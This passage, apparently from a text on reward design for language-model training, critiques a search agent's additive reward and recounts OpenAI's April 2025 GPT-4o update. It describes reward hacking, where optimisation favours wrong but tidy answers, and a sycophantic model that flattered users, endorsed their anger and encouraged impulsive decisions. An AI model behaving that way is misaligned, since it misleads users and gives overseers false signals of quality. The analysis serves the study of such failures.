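The reward is flawed because each part of the sum counts regardless of the others. Suppose a wrong answer with tidy, well-supported searching gets 0 for correctness and 0.5 for behaviour, while a partly correct answer after clumsy searching gets 0.6 for correctness and loses 0.15 for behaviour. The wrong answer scores 0.50 and the better one 0.45, so optimisation will favour the wrong one.

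Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but his table shows about one search per question. The table fits the reward better, which deducts points for extra searches.

His repair multiplies the four behaviour terms by a factor that is zero when the answer is entirely wrong:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\cdot B$$

Here F is the correctness score, from 0 to 1, and B is the weighted sum of the behaviour terms. In the example, the wrong answer now scores 0 and the partly correct one about 0.54. A smooth factor is better justified because it gives some credit to answers that are nearly right than by Verma's argument that it is necessary to keep the reward differentiable, since policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward. The formula also cancels the behaviour penalties when an answer is wrong, so a wrong answer after twenty searches scores the same as one after a single search.

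Verma concludes that the structure of the reward caused the collapse, because doubling the length limit didn't prevent it. That makes the length limit an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out the optimiser. Another of his experiments used the correctness score alone as the reward, which is effectively a version of the known-reward test. That run collapsed too, and he stopped it at around step 600. The weighted sum didn't collapse in a later experiment, though it gave worse results than the repaired reward. The later run probably included his new method for keeping entropy stable. If so, the reward lowered the accuracy, but unstable optimisation caused the collapse.

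The fall in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Two evaluations of a later checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. That 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point drop between steps 500 and 1,000, so the drop is convincing only if Verma measured both steps in exactly the same way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An independent score revealed the problem in the search agent's case. OpenAI had a harder case in April 2025, when most of its measurements looked good. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

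OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple sum shows how this can happen without a bug. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the candid answer wins by 1.25 to 1.05. At a weight of 1.5, the flattering answer wins by 1.95 to 1.75. The optimiser works correctly in both cases. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI presents its explanation as a belief rather than the result of a controlled experiment.)

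Before the release, offline evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was separate from the training data, but it measured much the same thing as the new reward: whether users liked an answer at the time. Its results would tend to improve along with the reward even if the answers were getting worse. The best-of-n test has the same weakness if the judges only say which answer they prefer. Asking them whether an answer agrees with a plainly mistaken user could reveal that the reward is faulty.
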